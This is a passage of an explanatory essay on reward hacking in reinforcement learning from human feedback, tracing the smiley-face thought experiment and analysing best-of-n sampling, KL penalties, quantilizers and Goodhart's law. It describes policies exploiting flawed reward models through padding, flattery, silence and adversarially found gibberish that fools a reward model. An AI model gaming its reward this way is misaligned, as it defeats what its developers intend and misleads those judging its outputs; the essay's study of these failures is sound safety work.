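# Do learned reward models have smiley-face optima? Evidence from pushing AI systems against learned measures of human approval

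## The smiley-face thought experiment and how reward models are trained

A reward model is a neural network that scores an AI system's response on how much people would like it. To build one, developers show people pairs of responses, record which one they prefer in each pair, and train the network to predict those choices. They then train a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to write responses that score well. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Since 2022, developers have used some version of it to train most widely used chatbots, often one in which another AI does part of the judging.

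The best-known objection to this kind of design predates it. In the 2000s Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, described an AI that learns from examples to value human smiles and then fills the galaxy with tiny molecular smiley faces, because its learned idea of a smile includes them. The scenario implies that if a system searches hard enough for high scores on a learned measure of approval, the top scores will go to things that people reject. Nobody could test this when Yudkowsky first argued it, but researchers can now test part of it by optimizing language models against reward models for as long as they like.

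### The proposal and the quarrel over it

The best-known form of the thought experiment is a response to a real proposal. In *Super-intelligent Machines* (2001), a column in the journal *Computer Graphics*, Bill Hibbard of the University of Wisconsin–Madison considered how people could live safely alongside machines far more intelligent than themselves. He had no faith in fixed rules such as Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, because rules are ambiguous and he pictured "a super-intelligent lawyer looking for loopholes". He proposed giving the machines learned values instead.

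Hibbard proposed that engineers first build fairly simple machines that learn to recognize happiness and unhappiness in human faces, voices and body language. They would then "hard-wire the result of this learning" into more complex machines as innate values, so that human happiness would reinforce a machine's recent behavior and human unhappiness would discourage it. Hibbard recognized that a badly chosen target could go wrong, and warned that a machine that maximized average happiness might learn to cause the deaths of unhappy people. He did not discuss in the column the possibility that the recognizer could be mistaken about what happiness looks like.

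Yudkowsky criticized this point. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) had already mentioned in passing an AI trained on "making humans smile" that tiles the solar system with tiny smiley faces. Two years later, he circulated a draft chapter on AI risk that quoted Hibbard's column and extended the scenario to the galaxy. He asked whether a network that had learned to tell smiling faces from frowning ones would put a tiny picture of a smiley face in the same class as a smiling human. If so, a sufficiently powerful AI could get far more of what it valued by manufacturing molecular smiley faces than by making people happy.

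In an email headed *Re: Two draft papers*, Hibbard (2006) immediately objected that by the time people can build a superintelligence, they will also be able to build recognizers more accurate than any human, and that these "will certainly not be fooled" by molecular pictures. Hibbard then argued on a public page, *Reply to AIRisk* (2006), that the scenario contradicts itself because it requires an AI intelligent enough to control the galaxy but too unintelligent to tell a smiley face from a human face.

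The contradiction goes away if one keeps the two parts of Hibbard's 2001 design separate. Engineers train the recognizer early and then freeze it, while the agent plans, acts and grows more capable over the years. Nothing in the design updates the recognizer with what the agent later learns. The agent could correctly predict that people would not call a molecular smiley face a smile, and still be reinforced by a recognizer that classifies it as one. Yudkowsky (2006), replying on June 6, added that while the AI is weak it cannot make molecular smiley faces, so nobody labels one "not a smile". Once it can make them, their enormous number outweighs a few frowning humans.

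The part of Hibbard's reply that survives is his claim that a good enough recognizer may have no such blind spot. He defended it best in an email of June 15, 2006. He argued that people agree on how to classify things well enough to understand each other, so a sufficiently intelligent system reinforced for agreeing with people will learn to classify as they do, at least where a consensus exists. There is hardly a clearer consensus, he added, than that a molecular smiley face is not a human being. By then Hibbard had also dropped the hard-wiring. In a revised design from 2004, the system would keep learning to recognize happiness, with people's agreement as the reinforcement.

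Yudkowsky thought the revision moved the problem without solving it. In an email of June 12, 2006, he imagined the new system surrounding itself with molecular loudspeakers that chirp "Yes! Good job!", since it would also have to learn from examples what counts as agreement. This seems right as far as it goes. Human consensus can shape a classifier only through the cases on which someone was consulted. In all other cases, the outcome depends on how the learner extends the pattern, and Hibbard had no argument that the learner must do this as people would, except that an intelligent system surely will.

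### Many concepts fit the same examples

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Magical Categories*, gave the argument its fullest form. After quoting Hibbard's proposal and reply, the essay tells a story that Yudkowsky admits he never traced to a source. Army researchers want a neural network that detects camouflaged tanks. They take 100 photographs of tanks among trees and 100 of trees alone, train the network on half of each, and find that it classifies the other half perfectly. The Pentagon then tests the network on its own photographs and finds it no better than chance. The researchers had photographed all the tanks on cloudy days and all the empty forests on sunny ones, and the network had learned to recognize the weather. True or not, the story makes a fair point about testing. The researchers followed good practice by holding back photographs for the test, but those photographs had the same flaw as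 the training set and so could not reveal it.

The essay then distinguishes two abilities that Hibbard had conflated in his reply. Telling two pictures apart is trivial, since a computer can compare them pixel by pixel. Deciding whether a new picture belongs with the positive or the negative examples is a different kind of problem, because a black-and-white image 256 pixels on a side has 65,536 pixels and no extra one that labels it as a smile.

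Even a million labeled images leave a vast number of concepts possible. There are 2^65,536 possible images of that size, and the essay counts any way of sorting all of them into yes and no as a concept, so there are 2^(2^65,536) concepts. Each labeled image rules out half of the remaining concepts, so a million labels reduce the exponent by a million, but the exponent has almost twenty thousand digits.

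Yudkowsky illustrates this with a small labeled training set and an unlabeled set that the AI encounters after it has become superintelligent. The table sorts both sets by two competing concepts.

| Items | Label in training | "A smiling person" | "Anything smile-shaped" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three human smiles | yes | yes | yes |
| Four frowns, two cats, a boat, a car | no | no | no |
| A new human smile | none | yes | yes |
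| New frowns and cats, galaxies, nanofactories | none | no | no |
| Two molecular smiley faces | none | **no** | **yes** |

Both concepts fit every label and differ only in the last row. Which one the AI learns depends on its inductive bias, the built-in tendency of a learning method to generalize in some ways and not others. Nothing guarantees that it will learn the correct concept, which depends on what people want.

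How much does this prove? Less, I am tempted to say on Hibbard's behalf, than the size of the numbers suggests.

The same count applies to the new human smile in the third row. The training labels don't determine how to classify it either, yet trained networks routinely recognize new smiles. Their inductive bias evidently resembles the human one in ordinary cases. People disagree about how far the resemblance extends beyond those cases. Settling that requires experiments on real trained networks, not counting concepts, which is why later disputants have argued over networks that generate faces.

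Yudkowsky does offer a reason to expect the resemblance to fail. He argues that when people refuse to count a molecular smiley face as a smile, they rely on their values as well as on what they see. Someone sorting paintings would say that the Mona Lisa is smiling, though she is only paint. What counts as a smile depends on the purpose of the sorting, and a handful of labels reveals little about that purpose. His harder example is Terri Schiavo, a severely brain-damaged woman whose life support was publicly fought over in the United States. Pictures of living and dead people from ancient Greece could not teach an AI whether switching off that support was murder, because nobody in ancient Greece was in her condition and the considerations that matter in her case did not affect the labels.

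This argument is persuasive for cases that divide people, but weaker for the smiley face, which people already agree is a bad outcome. It also assumes that labels are the learner's main source of information, which isn't true of modern reward models. Developers build these models from language models already trained on a vast amount of human writing, including some about this thought experiment. Hibbard's side therefore has a better case than it did in 2006, though what a network has learned doesn't necessarily determine the score it outputs.

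### A wrong concept and a wrong target

*Magical Categories* describes a second disaster near its end, which readers often confuse with the first. In this one, the AI's concept of a smile covers exactly the facial expressions that Hibbard would call smiles. The AI behaves well while it is weak, because it can produce smiles only by pleasing its programmers. When it becomes powerful enough, it wires human faces into permanent smiles and starts making copies of them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom later called this kind of outcome perverse instantiation, in which an AI satisfies its goal as stated in a way that defeats what its designers intended.

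With the molecular faces, the learned concept is wrong off-distribution, that is, on inputs unlike the model's training examples. With the wired faces, the concept is right, but making smiles the goal was a mistake. To tell the cases apart, we can show people the object and ask whether it is a human smile. They will say no to the molecule and yes to the wired face, though the wired face will horrify them.

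In *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*, Hibbard (2012) eventually accepted that an AI of the kind he had proposed would modify humans to make them easier to satisfy, an outcome close to the wired faces. He declared the smiley-face argument moot but never accepted that the recognizer would make the mistake, so the original disagreement remained unresolved.

Experiments on reward models can show whether a model has learned the wrong concept, meaning that it gives high scores to things that the people whose judgments it learned from would reject. They provide little evidence about whether human approval was a good target. Flattery can involve either problem. If people chose flattering responses when they made the comparisons, a reward model that favors flattery has learned their preferences correctly, and the problem is the target. But if the model favors flattery so heavy that the same people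 would dislike it, it has learned their preferences incorrectly.

### From comparisons to a score

A 2015 contribution to Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* contains a version of the thought experiment that is close to present practice. It describes a learning algorithm that receives examples of smiling humans "labeled as high-value events" and behaves well at first. Reward models are trained on comparisons instead of labels, mostly because people find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to grade one answer on a scale.

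An annotator sees a prompt, such as "Why is the sky blue?", and picks one of two responses, A or B. The responses usually come from the language model that the developers want to improve. Developers collect many thousands of these choices.

The reward model is typically a language model with its last layer replaced. Where the original layer produced probabilities for the next word, the new one produces a single number, the score r, for a whole response to a given prompt. A formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 connects the scores to the choices:

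P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Equal scores give a probability of one half, and the probability approaches 1 as A's lead grows. Training adjusts the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimizing the average, over all comparisons, of

loss = −ln P(preferred response beats rejected response)

Suppose the network gives A a score of 1.5 and B a score of 0.5. The difference is 1, so the predicted probability that people prefer A is 1 / (1 + e^−1), or about 0.73. If the annotator chose A, the loss is −ln 0.73, about 0.31, and training moves the two scores slightly further apart. If the annotator chose B, which the network gave a probability of only 0.27, the loss is about 1.31, and training moves the scores closer together with an adjustment nearly three times as large. When 73 annotators in 100 choose A, the adjustments roughly cancel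 and the difference settles at about 1.

The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, which matters for the smiley-face prediction. The network could add 100 to both scores without changing the loss, so a score of 4 has no meaning by itself.

A reward model's score also has no upper limit. A yes-or-no recognizer can at worst misclassify a molecular smiley face as a smile, but a reward model can score it above every real smile, and an optimizer searches for whatever scores highest.

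Annotators compare responses written by a working language model, and nearly all of these are passable prose on the subject. They hardly ever see strings of random symbols or one word repeated four hundred times. The reward model still scores such strings, as it does any text, but the scores come almost entirely from its inductive bias rather than the data. These strings correspond to the molecular faces in the table's last row. Developers usually check a reward model by measuring how often it agrees with annotators on held-out comparisons. This doesn't help much with such strings, because the held-out comparisons, like the army's spare photographs, come from the same collection as the training data.

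### From a score to a new model

Once developers have a reward model, they use it to change what the language model writes. The language model being optimized is called the policy, and it defines a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. The reference policy is the same model before optimization.

In reinforcement learning, the policy generates responses to a batch of prompts and the reward model scores them. An algorithm then adjusts the policy's weights to make responses like the high-scoring ones more probable and responses like the low-scoring ones less probable. This cycle repeats many times, usually with the reward model frozen, much as in Hibbard's 2001 design. Some developers periodically pause to collect new comparisons of the policy's current responses, which is closer to the 2004 revision.

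Best-of-n sampling is simpler and doesn't change the policy's weights. The reference policy generates n responses to a prompt (perhaps 16), the reward model scores them, and the user receives the one with the highest score.

Either way, the output drifts from what the reference policy would have written, and researchers measure the drift by KL divergence. For each of many responses written by the new policy, they calculate how many times more probable the response is under the new policy than under the reference policy. They then average the natural logarithms of these ratios to get the divergence, in units called nats. If the new policy writes only responses of a kind that the reference policy produced one time in a thousand, and keeps their relative proportions, the divergence is ln 1000, about 6.9 nats. Many training runs include a KL penalty, a term in the objective that lowers the policy's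 reward as it drifts, so a departure from the reference policy improves the objective only if it raises the score by more than the penalty.

For part of the work, some developers use an AI judge instead of a separate reward model. An AI judge is a general language model that they prompt to grade responses, often against a written list of criteria called a rubric. The same worry applies to AI judges, although they produce their grades differently.

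All these scores are proxies, and the one that the optimizer increases is called the proxy reward. To check whether the responses are improving, researchers need a gold reward, which is a better measure of quality, such as fresh human judgments. Ideally, both rewards rise together. Overoptimization is the stage at which further gains in proxy reward reduce gold reward.

### Four claims inside one story

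The smiley-face thought experiment combines several claims that require different evidence, and a person can consistently accept some and reject others.

1. **Bad high-scoring inputs exist.** Somewhere among all possible responses there are some that the reward model scores highly and people would reject. In the strong version these include an off-distribution optimum, an input unlike the training data that scores higher than any good ordinary response. One way to look is to search deliberately for adversarial inputs, which a model misjudges and a person does not. A single clear find proves existence. A failed search proves much less, since the space of texts is far too large to cover.

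2. **An optimizer reaches them.** Reinforcement learning can strengthen only what the policy happens to write. If a string of symbols would score 50 but the policy would not produce it in a billion attempts, the string might as well not be there. An attacker who can inspect the reward model's weights faces no such limit, so success by an attacker does not show that ordinary training would end up in the same place.

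3. **They are alien and not merely flawed.** A response padded to three times its useful length may win a high score, and so may one that opens by praising the user's question. These are mundane exploits, faults that any reader recognizes as ordinary. A molecular smiley face corresponds to an alien exploit, an output that no person would take for an attempt at the task, such as gibberish. Evidence of padding confirms that reward models have errors, which nobody on either side of the 2006 quarrel needed to deny. It does not show that their highest scores lie somewhere inhuman.

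4. **A powerful system would produce them in bulk.** The galaxy enters only here. Hibbard's design makes the recognizer's verdicts the AI's values by stipulation, so an AI that can manufacture what the recognizer rewards has every reason to do so. A reward model's role is usually more modest: it shapes the policy during training, and developers then release the policy without it. Whether an agent with that history would adopt the reward model's scores as its own goal is a separate matter, and no quantity of high-scoring gibberish can decide it.

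## How best-of-n sampling and KL penalties limit the search

A reward model's high scores for absurd texts do no harm as long as the policy never writes such texts. How far the policy strays from ordinary writing depends on the optimization method, and simple algebra gives the limits for the two most common ones. Best-of-n sampling has a fixed limit that holds whatever the reward model's errors are. A KL penalty also limits how far the policy strays, but a large enough error in the reward model can outweigh the penalty.

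### The ceiling on best-of-n sampling

Best-of-n sampling can return only a response that appears among n samples drawn from the reference policy. A response with probability p under that policy appears at least once with probability at most n × p, so best-of-n sampling can multiply a response's probability by at most n.

The same argument covers a whole class of responses. Suppose the reference policy produces gibberish once in a trillion responses, and the reward model scores gibberish above everything else. With n = 60,000, best-of-n would still return gibberish at most once in about 17 million responses. The size of the gap between the gibberish's score and a good answer's, whether one point or a million, makes no difference because best-of-n uses only the order of the scores.

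The KL divergence follows from the same reasoning. Give each response a rank u between 0 and 1, the fraction of the reference policy's responses that score no higher. For a response of rank u to win, the other n − 1 must all rank lower, which has probability u^(n−1), and any of the n attempts could be the winner. Best-of-n therefore multiplies the probability of a response by n × u^(n−1), which reaches the ceiling of n only at the very top. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this factor over the winning responses. The average of ln u over the winners is −1/n, so

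KL = ln n + (n − 1) × (−1/n) = ln n − (n − 1)/n

For n = 16 this gives about 1.8 nats, and for n = 1,000 about 5.9. The largest best-of-n experiment in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, used n = 60,000, which gives about 10 nats. Going further soon becomes impractical, since 20 nats would take about 1.3 billion attempts per prompt.

This formula is only an upper bound on the divergence, as Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy*, though researchers had long treated it as exact. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one of which scores higher. Even if selection returned the better output every time, the divergence would be only ln 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula keeps growing with n. The derivation above fails here because it assumes that the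 n attempts are all different. The formula is close to exact for long responses, which a model almost never repeats word for word.

The ceiling on how much best-of-n can raise a response's probability applies to good responses as well as bad ones. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) proved in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* that when the reward model is imperfect, the quality any selection method can guarantee depends on how well the reference policy covers high-quality responses. They also proved that best-of-n can do worse once n passes a critical size. The ceiling doesn't prevent this, because it restricts only responses the reference policy rarely writes. If one response in fifty is padded and the reward model scores padded responses above the rest, best-of-16 can return a padded response more than a quarter of the time.

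### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor proposed a ceiling of this kind as a safety measure years before developers trained chatbots on reward models. Taylor was a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded. Taylor started from the worry behind the smiley faces, that an agent which picks the highest-scoring action will pick one whose score leaves out something people care about.

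Taylor's alternative, the quantilizer, starts from a distribution of actions that people have some reason to trust, such as the actions a person would be likely to take. It ranks these actions by score and picks one at random from the top fraction q. MIRI's announcement, *New paper* (2015), describes the quantilizer as a compromise between a human and a maximizer.

Picking at random from the top tenth makes each action in that tenth ten times as likely as under the trusted distribution, and no action more than that. If actions have hidden harms that the score ignores, the average harm can therefore rise by a factor of ten at most, even if an adversary chose where to put the harms. In general the factor is 1/q, so a quantilizer with q = 0.01 does at most 100 times as much harm on average as the trusted distribution. The essay *when to use quantilization* explains why this is the best available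 tradeoff. If a strategy makes some action much more likely than this limit allows, an adversary can put all the hidden harm on that action. Among the strategies that stay within the limit, quantilizing gets the highest score.

The same cap applies to best-of-n sampling, with n in place of 1/q, so sampling this way multiplies the average hidden harm of a response by at most n, however that harm is measured. This limit is reassuring at n = 16 but weak at n = 60,000, where a disaster that the reference policy causes once in 100,000 responses could happen about 45% of the time.

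Quantilizers have drawn three main objections. One is that someone has to supply the trusted distribution and choose q. *Embedded Agency* (2019) points out that lowering q looks like an improvement until something goes wrong, and that the failure may be sudden. The essay adds that the guarantee covers only hidden costs. If actions can also have unlimited hidden benefits, favoring high scores may lose them, and only plain imitation has a guarantee.

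Taylor raised the third objection, that quantilizers behave poorly when they choose repeatedly. This is serious for language models because the increases in probability multiply. If a model picks every token (a word or piece of a word) from the better half of its options, each token can double the probability of a given text, so a text of 2,048 tokens can become 2^2,048 times as likely. The cap is only useful if it applies to whole responses, as it does in best-of-n.

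### What a KL penalty makes optimal

In reinforcement learning, the usual limit is a KL penalty. A recent textbook, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), gives the standard reason for it, which is that a policy trained on the learned reward alone may exploit the reward model's errors. For each prompt, training tries to maximize

average score − β × KL divergence from the reference policy

The KL penalty subtracts β points from the score for each nat the policy moves away from the reference policy. With β = 0.1, moving ten nats away subtracts one point.

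The policy that maximizes this has a simple form. Write π_ref(y) for the probability of response y under the reference policy and r(y) for its score, and define

π*(y) = π_ref(y) × e^(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to 1. Rearranging the definition gives r(y) = β ln(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β ln Z. Substitute this for the score in the objective, and for any policy π it becomes

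β ln Z − β × KL(π from π*)

The first term doesn't depend on π. The second is never positive, because a KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when π equals π*. So the optimum is π*, which is the reference policy with the probability of each response multiplied by e^(r/β).

Now compare two classes of responses, good and bad. Let all the good ones have score r_g and the bad ones r_b, and let the reference policy produce the two classes with probabilities q_g and q_b. Under the optimal policy, the odds of bad to good are (q_b/q_g) × e^((r_b − r_g)/β). Bad responses overtake good ones when

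(r_b − r_g)/β > ln(q_g/q_b)

In words, the bad class wins when its score lead divided by β exceeds the logarithm of how much rarer it is.

For a mundane exploit, suppose that one response in a hundred is badly padded and that padding earns one extra point. Padded responses become the majority if β is below 1/ln 99, or about 0.22.

Unlike best-of-n, the optimal policy has no fixed limit on how much it can raise a response's probability. The factor e^(r/β) is unbounded because r is, so a large enough error can make an extremely rare response common. Keeping the total KL divergence small doesn't prevent this, because the divergence is an average. Suppose the reference policy writes a certain text with probability e^−100, or about 4 in 10^44. A policy that writes this text one time in ten, and otherwise behaves like the reference policy, has a KL divergence of only 9.7 nats. Best-of-60,000 has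 a slightly larger divergence, yet it would almost certainly not produce the text in the lifetime of the universe. This difference is most dangerous when a reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that enormous errors are not vanishingly rare.

In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) showed that best-of-n with a random number of attempts nearly matches the optimal KL-penalized policy when scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1. At equal average score, its KL divergence came within 0.007 nats of the optimal policy's. Replacing each score with its rank always produces this even spread, and it doesn't change which response best-of-n picks. But it drastically changes the KL-penalized policy, because it erases how far ahead the top response is. The near-match therefore doesn't carry over to a reward model that scores a few strange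 texts far above everything else.

### When gibberish wins

*Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (Zhang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning to search for meaningless text that a leading open reward model would score highly. Its best attack produced responses of up to 2,048 tokens that scored 43.78 on average, while GPT-5's answers to the same prompts averaged 17.48. The question is whether that 26.3-point lead would ever be enough to make a policy under a KL penalty prefer the gibberish.

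That depends on how rarely the reference policy would write such a thing, for which there is no published figure. Assume that at each token it is e^5 times less likely, or about 150 times, to continue one particular gibberish string than to continue with a good answer. The string then costs 5 nats per token, or 10,240 nats over its full length. By the condition above, it wins only if

26.3/β > 10,240, so β < 0.0026

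Lowering β from 0.0026 to 0.0025 raises the probability that the optimal policy produces this string from about e^−125 to nearly 1.

This calculation concerns a single string, but the optimal policy can spread its probability over every string that scores as well, and that class of strings is more probable than any one member. *Potential emergence in LLM agents* (2026) gives a standard identity that splits the KL divergence into a term for moving probability between classes and a term for changing the relative probabilities of strings within a class. If a policy keeps the proportions within the gibberish class unchanged, only the first term contributes.

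How much this matters depends on how many such strings there are. If any of ten tokens would work equally well at each of the 2,048 positions, the class has 10^2,048 members. The KL divergence needed to reach it then falls by 2,048 × ln 10, or about 4,700 nats, and the threshold rises to 0.0048. Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that the class is large but still a tiny fraction of all gibberish. All 800 responses they evaluated from this attack beat the GPT-5 answers, whereas strings of random tokens scored −3.42 on average and never beat them.

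The assumption of 5 nats per token is more doubtful and may be too high. The high-scoring gibberish often repeats itself, and a language model that has just seen a phrase several times assigns a fairly high probability to seeing it again. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment that shows how small this effect can make the KL penalty for odd behavior.

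In one experiment, researchers trained a language model to play a teacher in a written conversation and rewarded it for positive sentiment in the student's replies. The reference policy was the base version of Mixtral, a model trained only to predict text. The researchers capped the KL divergence from this policy at 10 or 20 nats for a whole episode of 256 tokens, rather than penalizing it. With 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and each empty reply counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. Nearly all the divergence came in the first few turns. Once both sides had been silent for a while, more silence was also likely under the reference policy, so continuing added almost no divergence.

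Twenty nats over 256 tokens is less than 0.1 nats per token, far below the 5 assumed above. Cohen and colleagues conclude that developers should consider total KL divergence rather than KL per token. They also argue that the reference policy is a poor guide to what people would do. Since e^10 is about 22,000, even the smaller budget should exclude anything that happens in fewer than about one in 22,000 real conversations, and they find it implausible that human teachers stonewall a student that often. A model trained to predict people must assign some probability to simple patterns that it can't rule out, and reinforcement learning can then find those patterns.

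The table shows what different assumptions imply for β.

| Behavior | Score lead | Cost in nats | Wins if β is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| One gibberish string, 5 nats per token | 26.3 | 10,240 | 0.0026 |
| A class with ten choices per token | 26.3 | 5,524 | 0.0048 |
| 300 tokens at 5 nats, the rest at 0.1 | 26.3 | 1,675 | 0.016 |
| Gibberish as cheap as the teacher's silence | 26.3 | 20 | 1.3 |
| Padding, in one response out of a hundred | 1 | 4.6 | 0.22 |

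The fourth row is almost certainly too pessimistic, because silence is about the simplest possible pattern, while the winning gibberish mixes repeated programming terms with fragments of several languages, and the policy has to find the right ones. The true value probably lies between the second and third rows, though nobody has measured it.

By those figures, a KL penalty is good at excluding strange exploits but bad at excluding ordinary ones. To outweigh the penalty at β = 0.1, the single gibberish string would need a reward lead of more than 1,000 points, whereas a lead of less than half a point would be enough for padding.

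### What training can reach

The calculation so far describes the best possible policy under the objective, which training may not produce. With β = 0 there is no KL penalty, and the optimum is whichever possible text has the highest score. Even then, training doesn't go straight to that text, because reinforcement learning can reward only what the policy has sampled.

A training run might sample ten million responses. If the policy didn't change, any response much rarer than one in ten million, which corresponds to about 16 nats, would probably never appear. Even under the third row's assumptions, gibberish requires a hundred times as many nats. Producing the first row's string once would take about 10^4,447 samples on average.

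But reinforcement learning changes the policy as it trains. Best-of-n searches "very locally around the initial policy", as Gao and colleagues put it, while each step of reinforcement learning starts from the policy the previous step produced. Suppose one response in a thousand opens with a compliment, and the reward model scores compliments highly. After some updates, half of the responses open with a compliment, and a few open with two, which the reference policy would almost never have written. Training can then reinforce those. A policy can therefore travel hundreds of nats from its starting point without ever sampling a response that was improbable under the policy at that time.

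To reach high-scoring gibberish, a policy needs a path along which the score keeps rising. Such a path clearly exists from ordinary prose to padded or flattering prose, but the score may fall between ordinary prose and the gibberish. A half-garbled answer presumably scores closer to random tokens, at −3.42, than to a GPT-5 answer, at 17.48, so a policy that drifted that way would lose reward and turn back. Zhang and colleagues avoided this drop by scrambling the vocabulary, so that their attacking model wrote nonsense from the start. Their success proves that the high scores exist and that reinforcement learning can reach them from some starting points, but it is much weaker evidence that a policy starting from good prose would get there. Experiments on training itself are needed to show which loopholes a given policy will find.

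### Which recipes keep the penalty

Training recipes published in 2025 and 2026 differ on whether to use a KL penalty. Most of the case for dropping it comes from mathematics and similar subjects, where a program checks the final answer and there is no learned model of approval to exploit. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) summarizes the argument that a model learning to reason at length has to move far from its starting point. Dropping the penalty seems to improve accuracy only slightly. In *Self-Aligned Reward* (2025), removing it from a standard method raised average accuracy on mathematics tests from 53.4% to 54.0%.

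Some developers drop the KL penalty to save memory, since computing it requires keeping a copy of the reference policy loaded. *Aryabhata 2* (2026), which describes a model for science and mathematics problems, omits the penalty because the reference policy and the model being trained didn't fit together on the two graphics processors available. *DeepTool* (2026), a recipe for training models to use tools, also sets the penalty's coefficient to zero.

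Other papers report that training goes wrong without a KL penalty. In *APO* (2025), models that reason about images learned faster at first with no penalty but then began to decline, while the penalized ones kept improving steadily. In controlled experiments in *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), removing the penalty made the error rate rise during training when the reward came only at the end of a task. These failures don't have to involve a flawed reward, because a policy that changes too fast can lose abilities it had.

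In *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), a report on an openly released model, the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek kept the KL penalty in its training objective but varied the penalty's strength by subject. It found that a weak penalty, or none, could work better in mathematics. This fits the theory, since a penalty against exploiting errors in the reward is least useful where those errors are fewest. For general requests, DeepSeek used an AI judge with a separate rubric for each prompt.

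Two narrower projects keep the KL penalty specifically to guard against exploits. *ReviewGuard* (2026), which trains a model to review scientific papers, uses a coefficient of 0.1 to prevent overoptimization. *CatalyticMLLM* (2026), which presents a model for catalytic materials, lists degraded language, drifting formats and "exploitative outputs" among the problems the penalty is meant to prevent.

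The table above can't be applied directly to these coefficients. Many recipes use an algorithm called GRPO, which samples a group of responses to each prompt, subtracts the group's average score, and often divides by the standard deviation. If one gibberish response outscores seven others that score alike, it ends up about 2.6 standard deviations above the group's average, whether it led by 26 points or 26,000. Dividing therefore restores some of best-of-n's insensitivity to the size of a score. DeepSeek-V3.2 and Aryabhata 2 subtract the average but don't divide, so the size of an error still matters in those recipes.

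### What limits drift without a fixed penalty

Nearly all these recipes also use clipping. For each token in a sampled response, the algorithm divides the token's current probability by its probability when the response was sampled. Once this ratio leaves a narrow band, typically 0.8 to 1.2, in the direction the score favors, the token stops contributing to the update. Clipping therefore limits how much the policy changes in each round, but not its total change over many rounds, because each round starts from the latest version of the policy. If a token starts out rare enough and its probability grows by a factor of 1.2 in each of 100 rounds, it ends up about 80 million times as likely. *DeepTool* describes clipping as preventing excessive deviation from the reference policy, but the ratio in its formula compares the policy only with its own latest version.

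A KL penalty also gives no lasting protection if its reference policy moves. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) regularly replaces the reference policy with the current one. *Scaling Up RL* does too, because late in training the penalty can grow until it stops all progress. By the formula for the optimal policy, a round that reaches its optimum multiplies the probability of a response by e^(r/β), so m such rounds multiply it by e^(mr/β), the same as one round with a penalty of β/m. Ten rounds at β = 0.02 are then equivalent to one round at 0.002, which is below the threshold for even the single gibberish string. Real rounds stop well short of their optimum, so they weaken the penalty more slowly than this.

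DeepSeek-V3.2 has another safeguard that limits alien outputs more directly. While generating responses for training, the model samples only from the more likely tokens at each step, and DeepSeek applies the same restriction when it updates the policy. Any text that requires an excluded token has probability zero, so training can't reinforce it. This is a hard limit as long as those tokens stay outside the allowed set, but gibberish made of allowed tokens can still get through.

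The length of the training run also limits the search. Gao and colleagues found that without a penalty, KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so a run stopped halfway reaches about a quarter of the full run's divergence. In their experiments, a KL penalty had much the same effect on quality as stopping early.

Two papers tested whether a fixed KL penalty stops exploits in practice, and in both it failed to. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) tested rewards based on a model's own certainty, which tend to make its answers collapse into very short ones. A penalty of 0.005 delayed the collapse but did not prevent it. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained policies to please an AI judge, by default with no KL penalty, and then checked the results with a stronger judge. Even with penalty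 weights from 0.001 to 0.1, the policies exploited the weaker judge in much the same way. If these exploits are fluent habits that the original model already showed occasionally, each adds only a few nats of KL divergence, and a penalty of this size would probably not stop them.

Strengthening the KL penalty can prevent the agent from learning. Cohen and colleagues first tried an ordinary KL penalty in their teacher experiment and could not find a value that worked. Either the agent found a strategy whose reward far outweighed the penalty, or the penalty was so strong that the agent learned nothing.

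## What theory predicts when a reward model has errors

As a policy is optimized harder against a flawed reward model, its true quality may keep rising, level off or fall. The outcome depends on how large the rarest errors are and on whether they favor bad responses over good ones.

### Independent noise

Suppose that a response's score U is its true value V, the quality that a gold reward tries to measure, plus a random error X that has nothing to do with V. Let V and X follow normal distributions with mean zero and variances σ_V² and σ_X². To find the expected true value of a response that scores u, choose a number k that makes V − kU uncorrelated with U. The covariance of the two is σ_V² − k(σ_V² + σ_X²), which is zero when

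k = σ_V² / (σ_V² + σ_X²)

Uncorrelated normal variables like these are also independent, so V − kU averages zero at every score. The expected true value at score u is therefore k × u.

If the two variances are equal, k is one half, and on average half of any high score is error. With both standard deviations equal to 1, the winner in best-of-1,000 sampling has an average score of about 4.6 and an average true value of about 2.3. In best-of-60,000 sampling, the figures are about 6.0 and 3.0. The gap between score and true value widens, but the responses still get better. Gao and colleagues give the same formula and point out that if this were the only kind of error, gold reward would always rise with the score.

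If a reward model's errors have the same distribution, of any shape, for good and bad responses, selecting for high scores can't lower average true value below the reference policy's. A better response is at least as likely as a worse one to get the highest score, so a method that favors high scores also favors better responses, if only slightly. A smiley-face outcome therefore requires errors that depend on what the response is like.

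### Four forms of Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. In 2018, David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four mechanisms behind this, and *Embedded Agency* summarizes them.

*Regressional* Goodhart is the effect of noise derived above. A basketball team that drafts players on height alone will get some benefit, but less than it would from drafting on ability. *Extremal* Goodhart occurs when optimization goes outside the range in which the measure and the goal are correlated. *Embedded Agency* compares the difference between the two to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation, and adds that extremal failures are harder to anticipate because they can appear suddenly as a system scales up.

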